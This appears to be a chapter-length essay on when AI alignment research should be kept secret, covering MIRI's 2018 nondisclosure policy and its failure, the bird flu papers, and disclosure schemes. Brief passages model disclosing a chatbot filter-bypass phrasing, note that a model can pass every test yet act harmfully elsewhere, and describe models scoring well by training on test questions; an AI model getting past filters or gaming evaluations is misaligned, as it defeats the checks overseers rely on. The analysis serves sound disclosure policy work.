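One answer to this criticism is that solving alignment is more like an engineering project than a field of research. An engineering team doesn't need to learn everything about its subject, only the facts that help it build one thing. Small teams have built compilers, which translate code into instructions a computer can run, and complicated video game engines. If a few dual-use insights are enough to align an AI, a small group could keep them private and finish before less careful developers do.

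How much secrecy harms research depends largely on how progress happens. *The problem with infohazards as a concept* includes an argument about Claude Shannon, who developed information theory at Bell Laboratories in the 1940s. Engineers had assumed that speech, text and pictures each needed their own kind of channel. Shannon showed that every channel has a capacity measured in bits and can reliably carry any message that contains less information than that. One participant thought nobody else had been close to this idea, whereas several laboratories had been working towards the transistor. If alignment is like information theory, one or two people could find the central idea without an open research field.

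Others replied that applying an idea usually takes more work than having it. Steelmakers improved their methods long before anyone had a good theory of steel, and deep learning advanced largely through more data and computing power while theory lagged. One participant also questioned Shannon's importance, expecting that others would soon have invented error-correcting codes, a major application of his work, once digital computers made them useful.

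The engineering view also assumes that a small team will know when it has succeeded. Small teams can build compilers in private partly because they can find many of their mistakes by running thousands of programs through the compiler and seeing which ones fail. An alignment team can run tests too, but a model may behave well in every test and still do something harmful in a situation nobody tried.

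If alignment does depend on only a few facts, the team has to get each of them right. Suppose a plan rests on five claims and the team has a 90% chance of being right about each, independently. The chance that all five are right is 59%. If outside review raises the chance for each claim to 98%, the chance that all five are right rises to 90%. A team that needs to hide five insights therefore has a strong reason to find at least a few outsiders who will try to disprove them.

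## A test case: MIRI's undisclosed research from 2018

In November 2018, MIRI decided to keep its research private by default, which meant giving up most of its outside readers. It would still release some results, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares (2018), the executive director, explained the decision in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because it would provide the field with data on the consequences.

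The policy mainly affected research that MIRI had begun in 2017. Nearly all modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which gradually improves a model by adjusting its numbers in many small steps. Developers often can't tell how the finished model works. MIRI wanted a different foundation for AI, one that would be transparent and easy to direct from the start. It also wanted to test some alignment problems in software. Soares said that the team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, but he gave almost no other technical details.

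MIRI was small but growing quickly. According to its review of 2018, MIRI spent just over $3.75 million that year, compared with a budget of $2.1 million for 2017, and raised $5.1 million from 637 contributors. It hired three researchers in 2018 and wanted to bring the number of new hires to ten by the end of 2019. In 2020 it spent more than $7.4 million.

### Soares's reasons

Soares described the aim of the research as "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He worried that such understanding might be dual-use.

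An insight from MIRI's research might be like interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it does no harm. Or the insight might be like probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats on its own but was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Soares thought it very hard to predict which kind of insight MIRI would have, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

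Soares also wanted researchers to stop censoring themselves. Working out whether an idea was dual-use took a lot of effort, so many avoided ideas they hadn't checked. He wanted them "to not have walls within their own heads". Researchers reported that they could think more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private.

Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas in a year and needs a day to judge whether each is dangerous. Checking them all before talking to colleagues would take 100 days. If the researcher can discuss them privately first, and only ten turn out to be worth publishing, the checks take ten days. The benefit could be large, but Soares based his case on what researchers said about their own thinking, and he didn't compare the ideas that came out of open and closed meetings.

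His other reasons had little to do with danger. He thought time was short, and writing for outsiders takes time. He compared MIRI's ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with intuitions about electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists didn't need the notebooks and could wait for the equations. Soares had also found that people who read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood their purpose. He thought researchers might concentrate better if they didn't have to worry about how their work looked, as some start-up founders do when they work in secret. MIRI could also decide what to release, and to whom, once it understood its results better.

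Most of these reasons justify a delay rather than lasting secrecy. A researcher who needs privacy to explore half-formed ideas can still publish the ones that hold up. Only the dual-use worry is a reason to hide a finished result for years, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that outsiders had little use for the work. Both could be true if results that are of little use today become useful in ten years. In that case, the danger is distant and uncertain, while the group loses its readers immediately.

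### Costs and reactions

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback and persuade donors, and keeping secrets would take work. Delaying publication also made it more likely that someone else would waste effort finding the same results. He still expected the research to go faster overall.

Rob Bensinger, a member of MIRI's staff, shared the announcement on LessWrong under the title *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). Several sympathetic readers worried about its effects. A doctoral student who posts as TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on limiting what AI systems do, and said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights. Donald Hobson thought Soares had overlooked people who weren't researchers yet. He argued that a student who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its work, and that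 even rough notes would help.

Others partly agreed with MIRI. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building the field but made sense for an institute that wanted only to make progress itself. The commenter Davidmanheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where talking about how to prevent an attack might give someone the idea of carrying it out.

MIRI had ways to recruit people without showing them its research. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists and programmers and paid everyone's expenses. One participant joined full-time and four took internships. The next year MIRI thought it would probably end up with six to eight of the ten researchers it wanted.

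Donors were harder to convince. One reviewer who assessed safety groups for them objected that people shouldn't get money just because they say they are doing good work. A group might publish nothing because it has produced nothing worth publishing. Even so, by December 2020 MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, more than in all of 2018. But 69% of it came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, up from 27% in 2018. Secrecy may have put off donors who had to judge MIRI by its papers, or Open Philanthropy may just have become more generous. As a LessWrong commenter remembered it, the foundation had once made MIRI a large grant because it liked one of the institute's published papers. If so, the reputation MIRI had earned from its published work was helping to fund its secret research.

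### Working under the rule

The rule was less strict than it sounds. When Evan Hubinger joined MIRI, he arranged to keep publishing his research by default, because he thought making AI safe would take an entire field. A staff member said that if everyone on a project thought the work should obviously be public, they could publish it without much bureaucracy. The policy was meant to help researchers who felt unsure. The staff member also warned that researchers often decide too quickly that their work is obviously safe, because their field rewards them for publishing.

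People on the undisclosed projects had less freedom. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Buck Shlegeris (2019) wrote that he spent about half his time on technical research and half on recruitment and outreach. He could describe the research only as thinking about various kinds of math and writing programs related to it, and he warned there were many questions he couldn't answer.

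Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that the institute was strict about secrecy even before it announced its policy. She said researchers were told not to ask each other about their work, because someone might then have to reveal that they were on a secret project. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people working on similar things. She also said that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, saying that discussing it could bring the danger closer. She linked this atmosphere to her mental health crisis in 2017.

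Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known writer in the same community, replied that Taylor had left out the influence of another social group, which he thought was the real cause. Taylor responded in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). She also corrected her first essay after people she wrote about clarified some details. Outsiders can't determine what made someone ill, but they can judge the rule about questions separately.

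One commenter pointed out that people who do classified work for governments routinely live with such rules. Taylor answered that this rule hid only who was on a secret project, and that a rival would learn almost nothing from knowing that. She suggested that MIRI could have let people say they were on a secret project without saying which one. Her alternative looks better, since it would have protected the research just as well and made conversations much easier. When another reader suggested that many researchers had preferred to say nothing because it was simpler, she replied that the rule was compulsory.

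*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests that a single institute could share research internally while keeping it secret from outsiders, but judges that MIRI had not managed this. If Taylor's account is right, some people inside MIRI could no longer read its researchers' work either. But she had left by the time of the formal policy, and Soares's description of closed rooms suggests that people on the same project could speak freely to each other.

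### "Largely failed"

Outsiders could follow the undisclosed research only through MIRI's own reports. In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody on the team expected the research to fail soon. In its review of that year, MIRI described its progress as steady and significant, though slower than it would have liked. A year later MIRI again reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. Around that time, one LessWrong reader worried that they would learn years later that MIRI had gradually realised the research was doomed.

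In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes his explanation that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They also thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments. The announcement didn't describe what the team had tried.

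In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now considered it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, and the public debate that followed ChatGPT had made this seem less hopeless. Influencing others, which MIRI had given up in 2018 to concentrate on research, was now its main work. At least one senior colleague disagreed and thought MIRI could still contribute most through research in the longer run.

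A MIRI employee has since blamed the institute's poor record of explaining its research partly on deliberate secrecy and partly on how hard the research is to explain. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked for a list of what the institute had produced and what it had cost, and assumed that MIRI had kept most of its work private for fear of information hazards. An employee replied that this fear was why MIRI had closed its research, but that it published no complete list because it wanted to be free to try many unusual things without having to justify each one.

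The employee, who was giving a personal opinion, also considered MIRI's past research on the theory of agents, much of it public, a clear success. The employee thought a "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". This probably refers to the research begun in 2017. The dates don't match, but the employee described an ambitious project with many people, which fits that research.

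### Did anything leak?

MIRI has not reported a leak of its undisclosed results, and none of these accounts by current and former staff mentions a leak or an attempt to steal the results. A leak could still have happened without anyone noticing.

Suppose 20 people knew the results. If each had a 1% chance per year of leaking them, the chance of no leak in eight years would be about 20%. At Grimes's lowest rate, about 4 in a million, the chance of no leak would be over 99.9%. So if nothing leaked, MIRI's staff were probably more discreet than the higher rate implies, or nobody was very interested in what they knew.

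Outsiders probably had little interest in the research. Soares himself guessed that most of them would see no practical use for it. AI companies were making rapid progress with gradient descent, the method MIRI wanted to replace, and a thief would have had to learn an unfamiliar theory to understand the files. MIRI may well have kept its secrets for eight years, but that is little evidence of whether a safety group could protect a result that a large company wanted.

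Other researchers may have had some of the same ideas since 2018, but nobody outside MIRI can check without seeing its undisclosed research.

### Why the research failed

Soares didn't know whether to blame mistakes in carrying out the project, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the theory. He didn't list secrecy, but it could have contributed by keeping away people who would have noticed the mistakes or flaws.

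The problem's difficulty alone could explain the failure. Researchers who published everything hadn't solved alignment either, and MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen. But research on a hard problem can still produce useful partial results, and MIRI hasn't said whether this project had any.

There are also signs that the approach was wrong. Readers of the 2018 announcement raised technical doubts even though they had only a few sentences of description. Charlie Steiner pointed out that a program that recognises cats has to be complicated, and doubted that a different kind of model would change that. If he was right, replacing gradient descent would not have made AI systems easy to understand. John Maxwell thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for an agent changing the world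 to suit its preferences. MIRI may have had good answers to both. But if outsiders could find possible weaknesses in a short summary, they would probably have found more in the research itself.

It is less clear that MIRI would have changed course in response. A defender of the policy pointed out that most academics and companies had ignored MIRI's work when it was public. The few outsiders who engaged with it mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed, and that criticism is hard to act on. Shlegeris said in 2019 that the field was so divided that at least half the experts would think any given researcher's direction was misguided. MIRI also avoided the worst outcome that Kantrowitz feared, in which powerful people protect a cherished error. Soares and Yudkowsky came up with some of the ideas themselves but gave up on the project after about three years.

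MIRI's published work from the same period offers a rough comparison. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's theoretical research, predicted how much progress it would publish in each area in 2018 and later graded the results. On his scale, 1 means limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Area of published research | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an AI can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
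| How an AI can safely delegate to another system | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping an AI's parts from working against each other | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The average prediction was 2.4 and the average result was 1.6, so the published research also fell short. This suggests that this kind of research is hard even without secrecy. However, MIRI kept more of its work private that year than Garrabrant had expected, so unpublished progress may explain some of the shortfall. MIRI warned that the grades were not a good measure of its overall progress.

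Other people could use the work that MIRI did publish. For example, Hubinger, then an intern, worked with Garrabrant and three people outside MIRI on a paper about how a trained AI system might end up with goals of its own. In 2020 MIRI also published new mathematical frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning when none of one's hypotheses is exactly true. Researchers can build on parts of such work even if the larger plan fails. But the published work is an imperfect comparison for the undisclosed project, which relied more on software, involved different people and was a riskier bet. MIRI also chose which results to publish and said that they were unrepresentative.

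One failure can't show how much harm secrecy did, because projects this ambitious usually fail anyway. A grant-maker at Open Philanthropy once put the chance that MIRI's earlier theoretical research would be very helpful at about 10%. Suppose a project like this has a 10% chance of success if done openly, and secrecy either makes no difference or cuts the chance to 5%. If those two possibilities start out equally likely, the failure of one secret project raises the probability that secrecy does harm from 50% to only about 51%.

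MIRI could provide better evidence by giving its old research notes to a few trusted outsiders, without telling them what went wrong, and seeing how quickly they find the problems that its own staff took about three years to find. Until someone does this, the field has little of the data Clark hoped for, and a group that wants to replace gradient descent today can't learn from MIRI which ideas have already failed.

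## Partial secrecy: what to withhold, from whom and for how long

MIRI could have told other researchers which of its ideas had failed and kept the promising ones to itself. A group can also leave out a few details, show them only to chosen readers, or publish everything after a delay. The right choice depends on what the information is, who would use it and how soon it stops being dangerous.

### Different rules for different information

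In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom reached separate conclusions about openness regarding a developer's science and source code, its safety techniques, what its systems can do, and its goals.

Bostrom worried most about openness in science and code, because sharing them brings competitors closer together. A leader like Company A then has no time to pause for safety work, and would lose its lead if it used a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. He thought developers could still be open now and stop later, because research done long before advanced AI arrives will have spread by then whether or not they publish it. But a developer who keeps the option to stop can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise is one of the main reasons to favour openness.

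He had mixed feelings about openness on capabilities, because it helps society prepare but may also speed up a race. He generally welcomed openness about goals, since developers who expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners on safety.

He wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good". Developers find out quickly when their AI is less capable than they thought, but they can wrongly believe for a long time that it is safe. Outside critics will therefore probably help safety research more than capability research. Outsiders may also care more about safety than people who profit from the AI, though a very conscientious group of developers might care more than outsiders do.

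Bostrom added the condition that openness about safety should not reveal too much about other things. A company can explain how it filters dangerous requests without explaining how it trained the model, but MIRI could not have explained its new foundation for AI without revealing something about how to build AI. So his verdict applies to much of safety research but not to dual-use results, which people most want to hide.

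### Who gains more from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed judging such cases by comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

Publishing a result most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it. Other attackers gain little, because they either can't use the result or would have found it anyway. Who is in the zone depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, while working code also helps people who could not have written it. Trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

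Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, and ignore the argument, often made, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. That is sensible for a journal or a funder, but a single group can't impose a rule on anyone, so it still needs to know how much time it would gain by not publishing.

How much defenders gain from publication depends largely on whether a fix exists and how quickly it can reach everyone. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. Owners had no simple remedy except to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing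 a design for a uranium centrifuge in the 1960s would have helped a government build bombs but not protect people from them.

Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that many misuses of AI, like flaws in locks, are harder to fix than software flaws because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. A program that detects AI output may help, but attackers can test their output against it and use only what it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

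They left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth publishing. They also wrote mainly about research that gives people new abilities. Safety results can be different, because the people who most need them may be the developers whose systems are at risk.

### A weakness in a safeguard

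Suppose a researcher finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filter on a chatbot. Almost anyone could use it, so the Goldilocks zone is very wide. Many people also look for such tricks. Let us say that attackers find this one at a rate of r = 0.5% a day, which means they take 200 days on average. The chance that they have it by day s is 1 − exp(−rs). Adding this up over T days gives the expected number of days on which they can use it:

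T − (1 − exp(−rT)) / r.

The table shows the result for the first year in two cases. In the first, the company runs the chatbot on its own servers and can fix the filter 20 days after it learns of the problem. In the second, people have already downloaded the model, so the company can't change their copies.

| What the researcher does | Days of exposure if the company can fix it | Days of exposure if nobody can |
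|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 20 | 365 |
| Tells only the company | 1 | 197 |
| Tells nobody | 197 | 197 |

If the company can fix the filter, telling only the company is by far the best choice. Saying nothing is the worst, because the company can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. If nobody can fix the weakness, publishing nearly doubles the exposure. The researcher might still warn organisations that rely on the model, without describing the trick, so that they can switch to another model.

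A third case is a weakness in the way all developers train their models, which nobody yet knows how to remove. Suppose a few insiders would need ten years to find a remedy, but an open field would need only two. Publishing would then mean two years of exposure. Secrecy would mean about nine and a half, because attackers would probably find the weakness in the first year or so and could exploit it until the insiders found a remedy. So the lack of a remedy is a good reason for secrecy only if more researchers would not find one sooner.

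These numbers depend heavily on r. If attackers needed 50 years on average to find the weakness, ten years of silence would mean only about 340 days of exposure, and silence would be the better choice. The people who find a weakness cannot easily estimate r, because they know how hard it was for them to find but not how many others are looking for it.

### The bird flu papers

The best-documented attempt to publish part of a dangerous result was in biology. The H5N1 strain of bird flu began infecting people in 1997. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013), health authorities had confirmed 615 human cases by February 2013, 364 of them fatal. Nearly all of those infected had caught the virus from poultry. Scientists did not know whether it could ever spread easily between people.

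In 2011 two groups with US government funding produced evidence that bird flu might become able to spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a substitute for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside advisers, to review both papers before publication. In late 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never made such a recommendation before. The board had no legal power over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out.

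The board wanted some people to have the details, because health officials could use them to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The journals' editors agreed to consider the cuts only if flu researchers and health officials could still get the full papers, so the government began to look for a secure way to share them with approved readers.

Fouchier doubted that this would work. In an interview quoted in *Lessons from Suppressing Research*, he said his list of people who should have the details came to well over 100 organisations and probably 1,000 experts. He expected a secret to be "on the street" once more than ten people had it. He wanted to publish, which gave him a reason to argue that secrecy would fail. But if each of 1,000 readers had a 1% chance of leaking the details in a year, there would be ten leaks a year on average. At Grimes's lowest rate, the chance of any leak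 in a year would be 0.4%. Nobody knew which figure was closer to the truth for flu experts spread across the world.

In January 2012, 36 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which they later extended. In February, experts convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva decided that publishing the full papers after a delay would benefit public health more than publishing parts of them quickly, according to The Poultry Site's *Update on Bird Flu* (2012). CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reported that two Americans at the meeting, the board's chair Paul Keim and the senior health official Anthony Fauci, did not support full publication.

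The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. By then the government had spent about four months looking for a way to share the details without finding one. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that all the voting members now supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

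### Why the board changed its mind

The majority gave scientific reasons. They thought the papers would not let anyone make a virus that was both highly lethal and easy to spread, because Fouchier had explained that his virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe, not when the animals caught it through the air. New information had persuaded them that the details would help people who monitor wild viruses. They also feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be hoarding health information.

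The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus seemed as dangerous as its natural parent and that someone could misuse the details soon. They also doubted the benefits, because health officials had no system that could spot a dangerous new strain before it spread.

Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave a more practical explanation in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said the government had found that it "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for getting the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. The board itself mentioned complex questions, many of them legal.

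Both explanations could be true. If the danger looked smaller, the government had less reason to build an elaborate system, and without one the only options were to publish the details or keep them from people who could use them. Even so, the board's majority and dissenters agreed that governments urgently needed a way to share sensitive results with selected readers.

The attempt also came late. Fouchier had already told a conference about his virus, so the cuts would have hidden his method but not the fact that such a virus could be made. The government started designing its system when two journals already had the papers. The board wanted officials to deal with such problems early in a project, well before the researchers write a paper.

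Later that year, NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) listed four signs that a flu result may need special handling:

- It creates a virus that could do substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines and other defences are missing or inadequate.
- A person could misuse the result with little extra knowledge and with skills and equipment that are easy to get.

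The board suggested that researchers might delay publishing a result until defences were widely available. Nobody can say in advance how long that will take, or guarantee that it will happen.

### A vendor and a deadline

People who find flaws in software tell the vendor in private, give it time to prepare a repair and then publish. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for such flaws, has long given vendors 90 days. This arrangement is simpler because at first only the finder and the vendor need to know, and the vendor has both the means and the responsibility to fix the problem. The bird flu papers had no equivalent of a vendor, and 1,000 experts in many countries needed the details for defence.

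The deadline protects the public because a vendor that could keep a flaw secret forever would have little reason to spend money on fixing it. Bellovin wrote in *Lessons from Suppressing Research* that too many companies respond to a report by denying the flaw, questioning the finder's competence or threatening legal action. He thought many flaws get repaired only because someone has published them or might do so.

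A long deadline also gives attackers more time to find the weakness by themselves. At the rate in the earlier table, they have a 10% chance of finding it within 20 days and a 36% chance within 90. The best deadline is therefore about as long as an honest vendor needs to fix it.

This arrangement suits a weakness in one company's chatbot, but it is harder to use when the same weakness affects many developers. Suppose a researcher warns ten companies, and each independently has a 90% chance of fixing its models within a month. The chance that all ten do so is 35%. The researcher must then choose between exposing the slowest company's users and making everyone else wait. Warning ten companies also means many more people know about the weakness.

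Delaying disclosure works badly when nobody can supply a repair. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. But the danger was that readers would believe false text, and no vendor could fix that while OpenAI waited. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped to copy the model, objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, when delays for software flaws were often about one month.

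### Publishing the evidence but not the recipe

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Navaie, an engineer at Lancaster University, proposed making partial secrecy a normal part of safety research. Navaie suggested separating the evidence for a safety claim from details that would make an AI system more capable or help someone misuse it. Drug companies already do something similar when they publish their trial plans and the side effects, but not how they make the drug. Navaie set out four levels of disclosure in July 2026.

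| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0 | Code, data, tests and results, to everyone |
| L1 | The same, without dangerous prompts, weights or details of attacks |
| L2 | Sensitive material, to approved outsiders who repeat the experiments or try to break the result |
| L3 | The fact that the material exists now, and the material itself when the danger has fallen or a defence exists |

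The researcher who found the weak filter could use several levels of secrecy at once. A public paper would say how the tests worked and how often the filter failed. Two or three outsiders would get the phrases that got past the filter and confirm the result. The public would get the phrases after the filter was repaired.

A committee would decide whether to withhold material. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study and an outside expert. The committee would write down who could misuse the material, how much harm they might do, whether cuts or restricted access would be enough, which level applies and when to review the decision. The members would sign a public record. Anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee, and at least half of its members would have to be new.

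This would correct some of the faults that critics found in informal secrecy. Researchers would have to convince someone else that their work was dangerous, and a secret would not last for years just because nobody reconsidered it. Navaie also has some evidence that AI safety research needs more outside checks. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing one could be as high as 28%, and only one person classified the papers.

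The public record is the weakest part of the plan. It would list the kinds of material withheld, and a rival could learn from it what to look for, much as Flerov learned from the missing fission papers. A committee could keep the descriptions vague, but that would make them harder to challenge. For most safety results the record is worth the risk, because outsiders already know roughly what researchers study. For a secret that nobody else suspects, the record could do more harm than a leak of minor details.

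The US government failed to set up level L2 for bird flu. It should be easier here because far fewer people need access. If five reviewers each have a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of a leak that year is about 5%. A laboratory can find five reviewers for one paper without outside help, but a system for sharing many results among hundreds of researchers would face most of the problems of 2012.

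### Outsiders inside the company

Companies can also let outsiders examine secret work on site. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator who works inside a company can look at an unreleased model, or at test results the company would rather not publish, without any files leaving the company. This adds little to the risk of a leak. If 200 insiders each have a 1% chance of leaking a secret in a year, there is a 26% chance that nobody leaks it within eight months. Adding five evaluators lowers that chance to 25%.

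An outside evaluator who needs the company's permission to speak is not much better placed than an employee to report a danger. The evaluator is much more useful to the public if they can choose what to examine and can report dangers to a regulator without asking the company. The company can still ask the evaluator to keep its training methods secret, since a regulator rarely needs to know them to understand that a model is unsafe.

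Evaluators have to keep test questions secret from the developer. If a developer trains a model on the questions, even by accident, the model may do well without being any safer. For example, a model that would handle half of all dangerous requests correctly, but has learned the right answers to 30% of the test, will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, instead of 50%. Evaluators therefore withhold some questions and keep them out of training data. They can publish what the test measures, how they score it and a few examples. If the questions leak, they can write new ones. Sending private questions to a model on the developer's servers is risky, because the developer could store them.

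### The case for publishing much less

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, thinks partial measures like these are far too weak. Leake has urged people to stop publishing nearly all ideas about AI and to discuss them only in private, with alignment researchers they trust.

The argument starts from a race between one group that wants to build a superintelligence of any kind and another that wants to build a safe one. Leake thinks the second task is much harder, and the first group has more people and more money. An idea that helps both groups equally is therefore harmful, since it brings the dangerous result closer. Researchers should instead ask whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and Leake thinks very few ideas do.

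Leake also rejected several common excuses for publishing, arguing that even a small contribution to the wrong side helps it, that drawing more attention to an already public idea can do more harm, and that labelling an idea as dangerous reveals that it is powerful. Leake admitted that no good system for private sharing existed and that alignment would be harder without open discussion, but thought the present habit of publishing freely was worse. Leake made exceptions for some work, such as research on what goals an AI should have, because it reveals little about how to build one.

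Reinforcement learning from human feedback may be the best example of safety research that contributed to more powerful AI. The method trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and it may have drawn huge sums into building more powerful AI by turning an odd text predictor into a product that millions of people wanted. Others dispute how much it mattered.

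Critics replied that useful ideas about capabilities are rare and that having one is the easy part. The field produces far more ideas than anyone can test, so companies ignore most of them until experiments show they work. An idea that seems new to a safety researcher may already be known inside a leading company. Several critics also thought fear of publishing would make people afraid to think.

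Another objection is that secrecy could slow safety research more than it slows capabilities research. At least ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed that work up by less than 10%, and the accidental help they give by publishing must be smaller still. But if they stopped publishing, their own research might progress half as fast.

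Suppose alignment needs 20 more years at the present pace and superintelligence needs 12, so alignment arrives eight years too late. If silence halves the speed of alignment research and slows capabilities research by 5%, alignment takes 40 years and superintelligence 12.6, so alignment is 27 years late. If silence slows alignment research by only 2%, alignment takes 20.4 years and is 7.8 years late, slightly better than without silence. Silence helps only if it slows capabilities by a larger percentage than it slows alignment.

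Leake's question is therefore worth asking about a single result, but it is a poor reason to stop publishing in general. One unusual method might speed up capabilities more than all the other safety papers together, and a researcher who has found one should hesitate to publish it, but the average paper is nothing like that. One critic suggested that researchers first discuss ideas in small groups who trust each other, then decide how widely to release them. MIRI tried something like this, and its experience suggests that such a group should also include a few people who don't share its theory.

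### Delays and lasting secrets

The table sorts the main cases by how long the secret has to last.

| What to withhold | From whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Details of a weakness that a company can fix | Everyone except the company and a few reviewers | Users have the repair, usually within weeks |
| A training method that protects a lead | Rivals | The safety work is done, eight months for Company A |
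| Private test questions | Developers | Testers replace them |
| A weakness in models that people have already downloaded | Possible attackers | Few people use those models |
| A dual-use method with no defence | Everyone except a few approved researchers | Someone builds a defence |
| Weights of a dangerous model | Everyone without permission to run it | The model is no longer dangerous, perhaps never |

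The first two cases need only a delay, and rivals probably won't rediscover even a heavily studied method within eight months. Many chatbot weaknesses are easier to find than such a method, which is a reason to repair them quickly rather than to give up on the delay. Test questions have to stay secret for as long as the test is in use, but testers decide how long that is.

The other three need a secret that lasts. Weights are the most promising of them, because nobody will arrive at the same billions of numbers independently. The owner has to prevent theft and accept that a rival may eventually train an equally dangerous model. Attackers can find a weakness in a downloaded model by testing their own copy for as long as they like, so keeping the weakness secret only delays its discovery.

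A dual-use method is the hardest case. If many people are working on the same problem, the method will probably not stay secret for ten years, and the group hiding it may not know whether ten years is long enough to build a defence. The group could shorten the time needed by giving the method to a few people who can build a defence and paying them to do it. It could also set a date to reconsider whether to keep the method secret.
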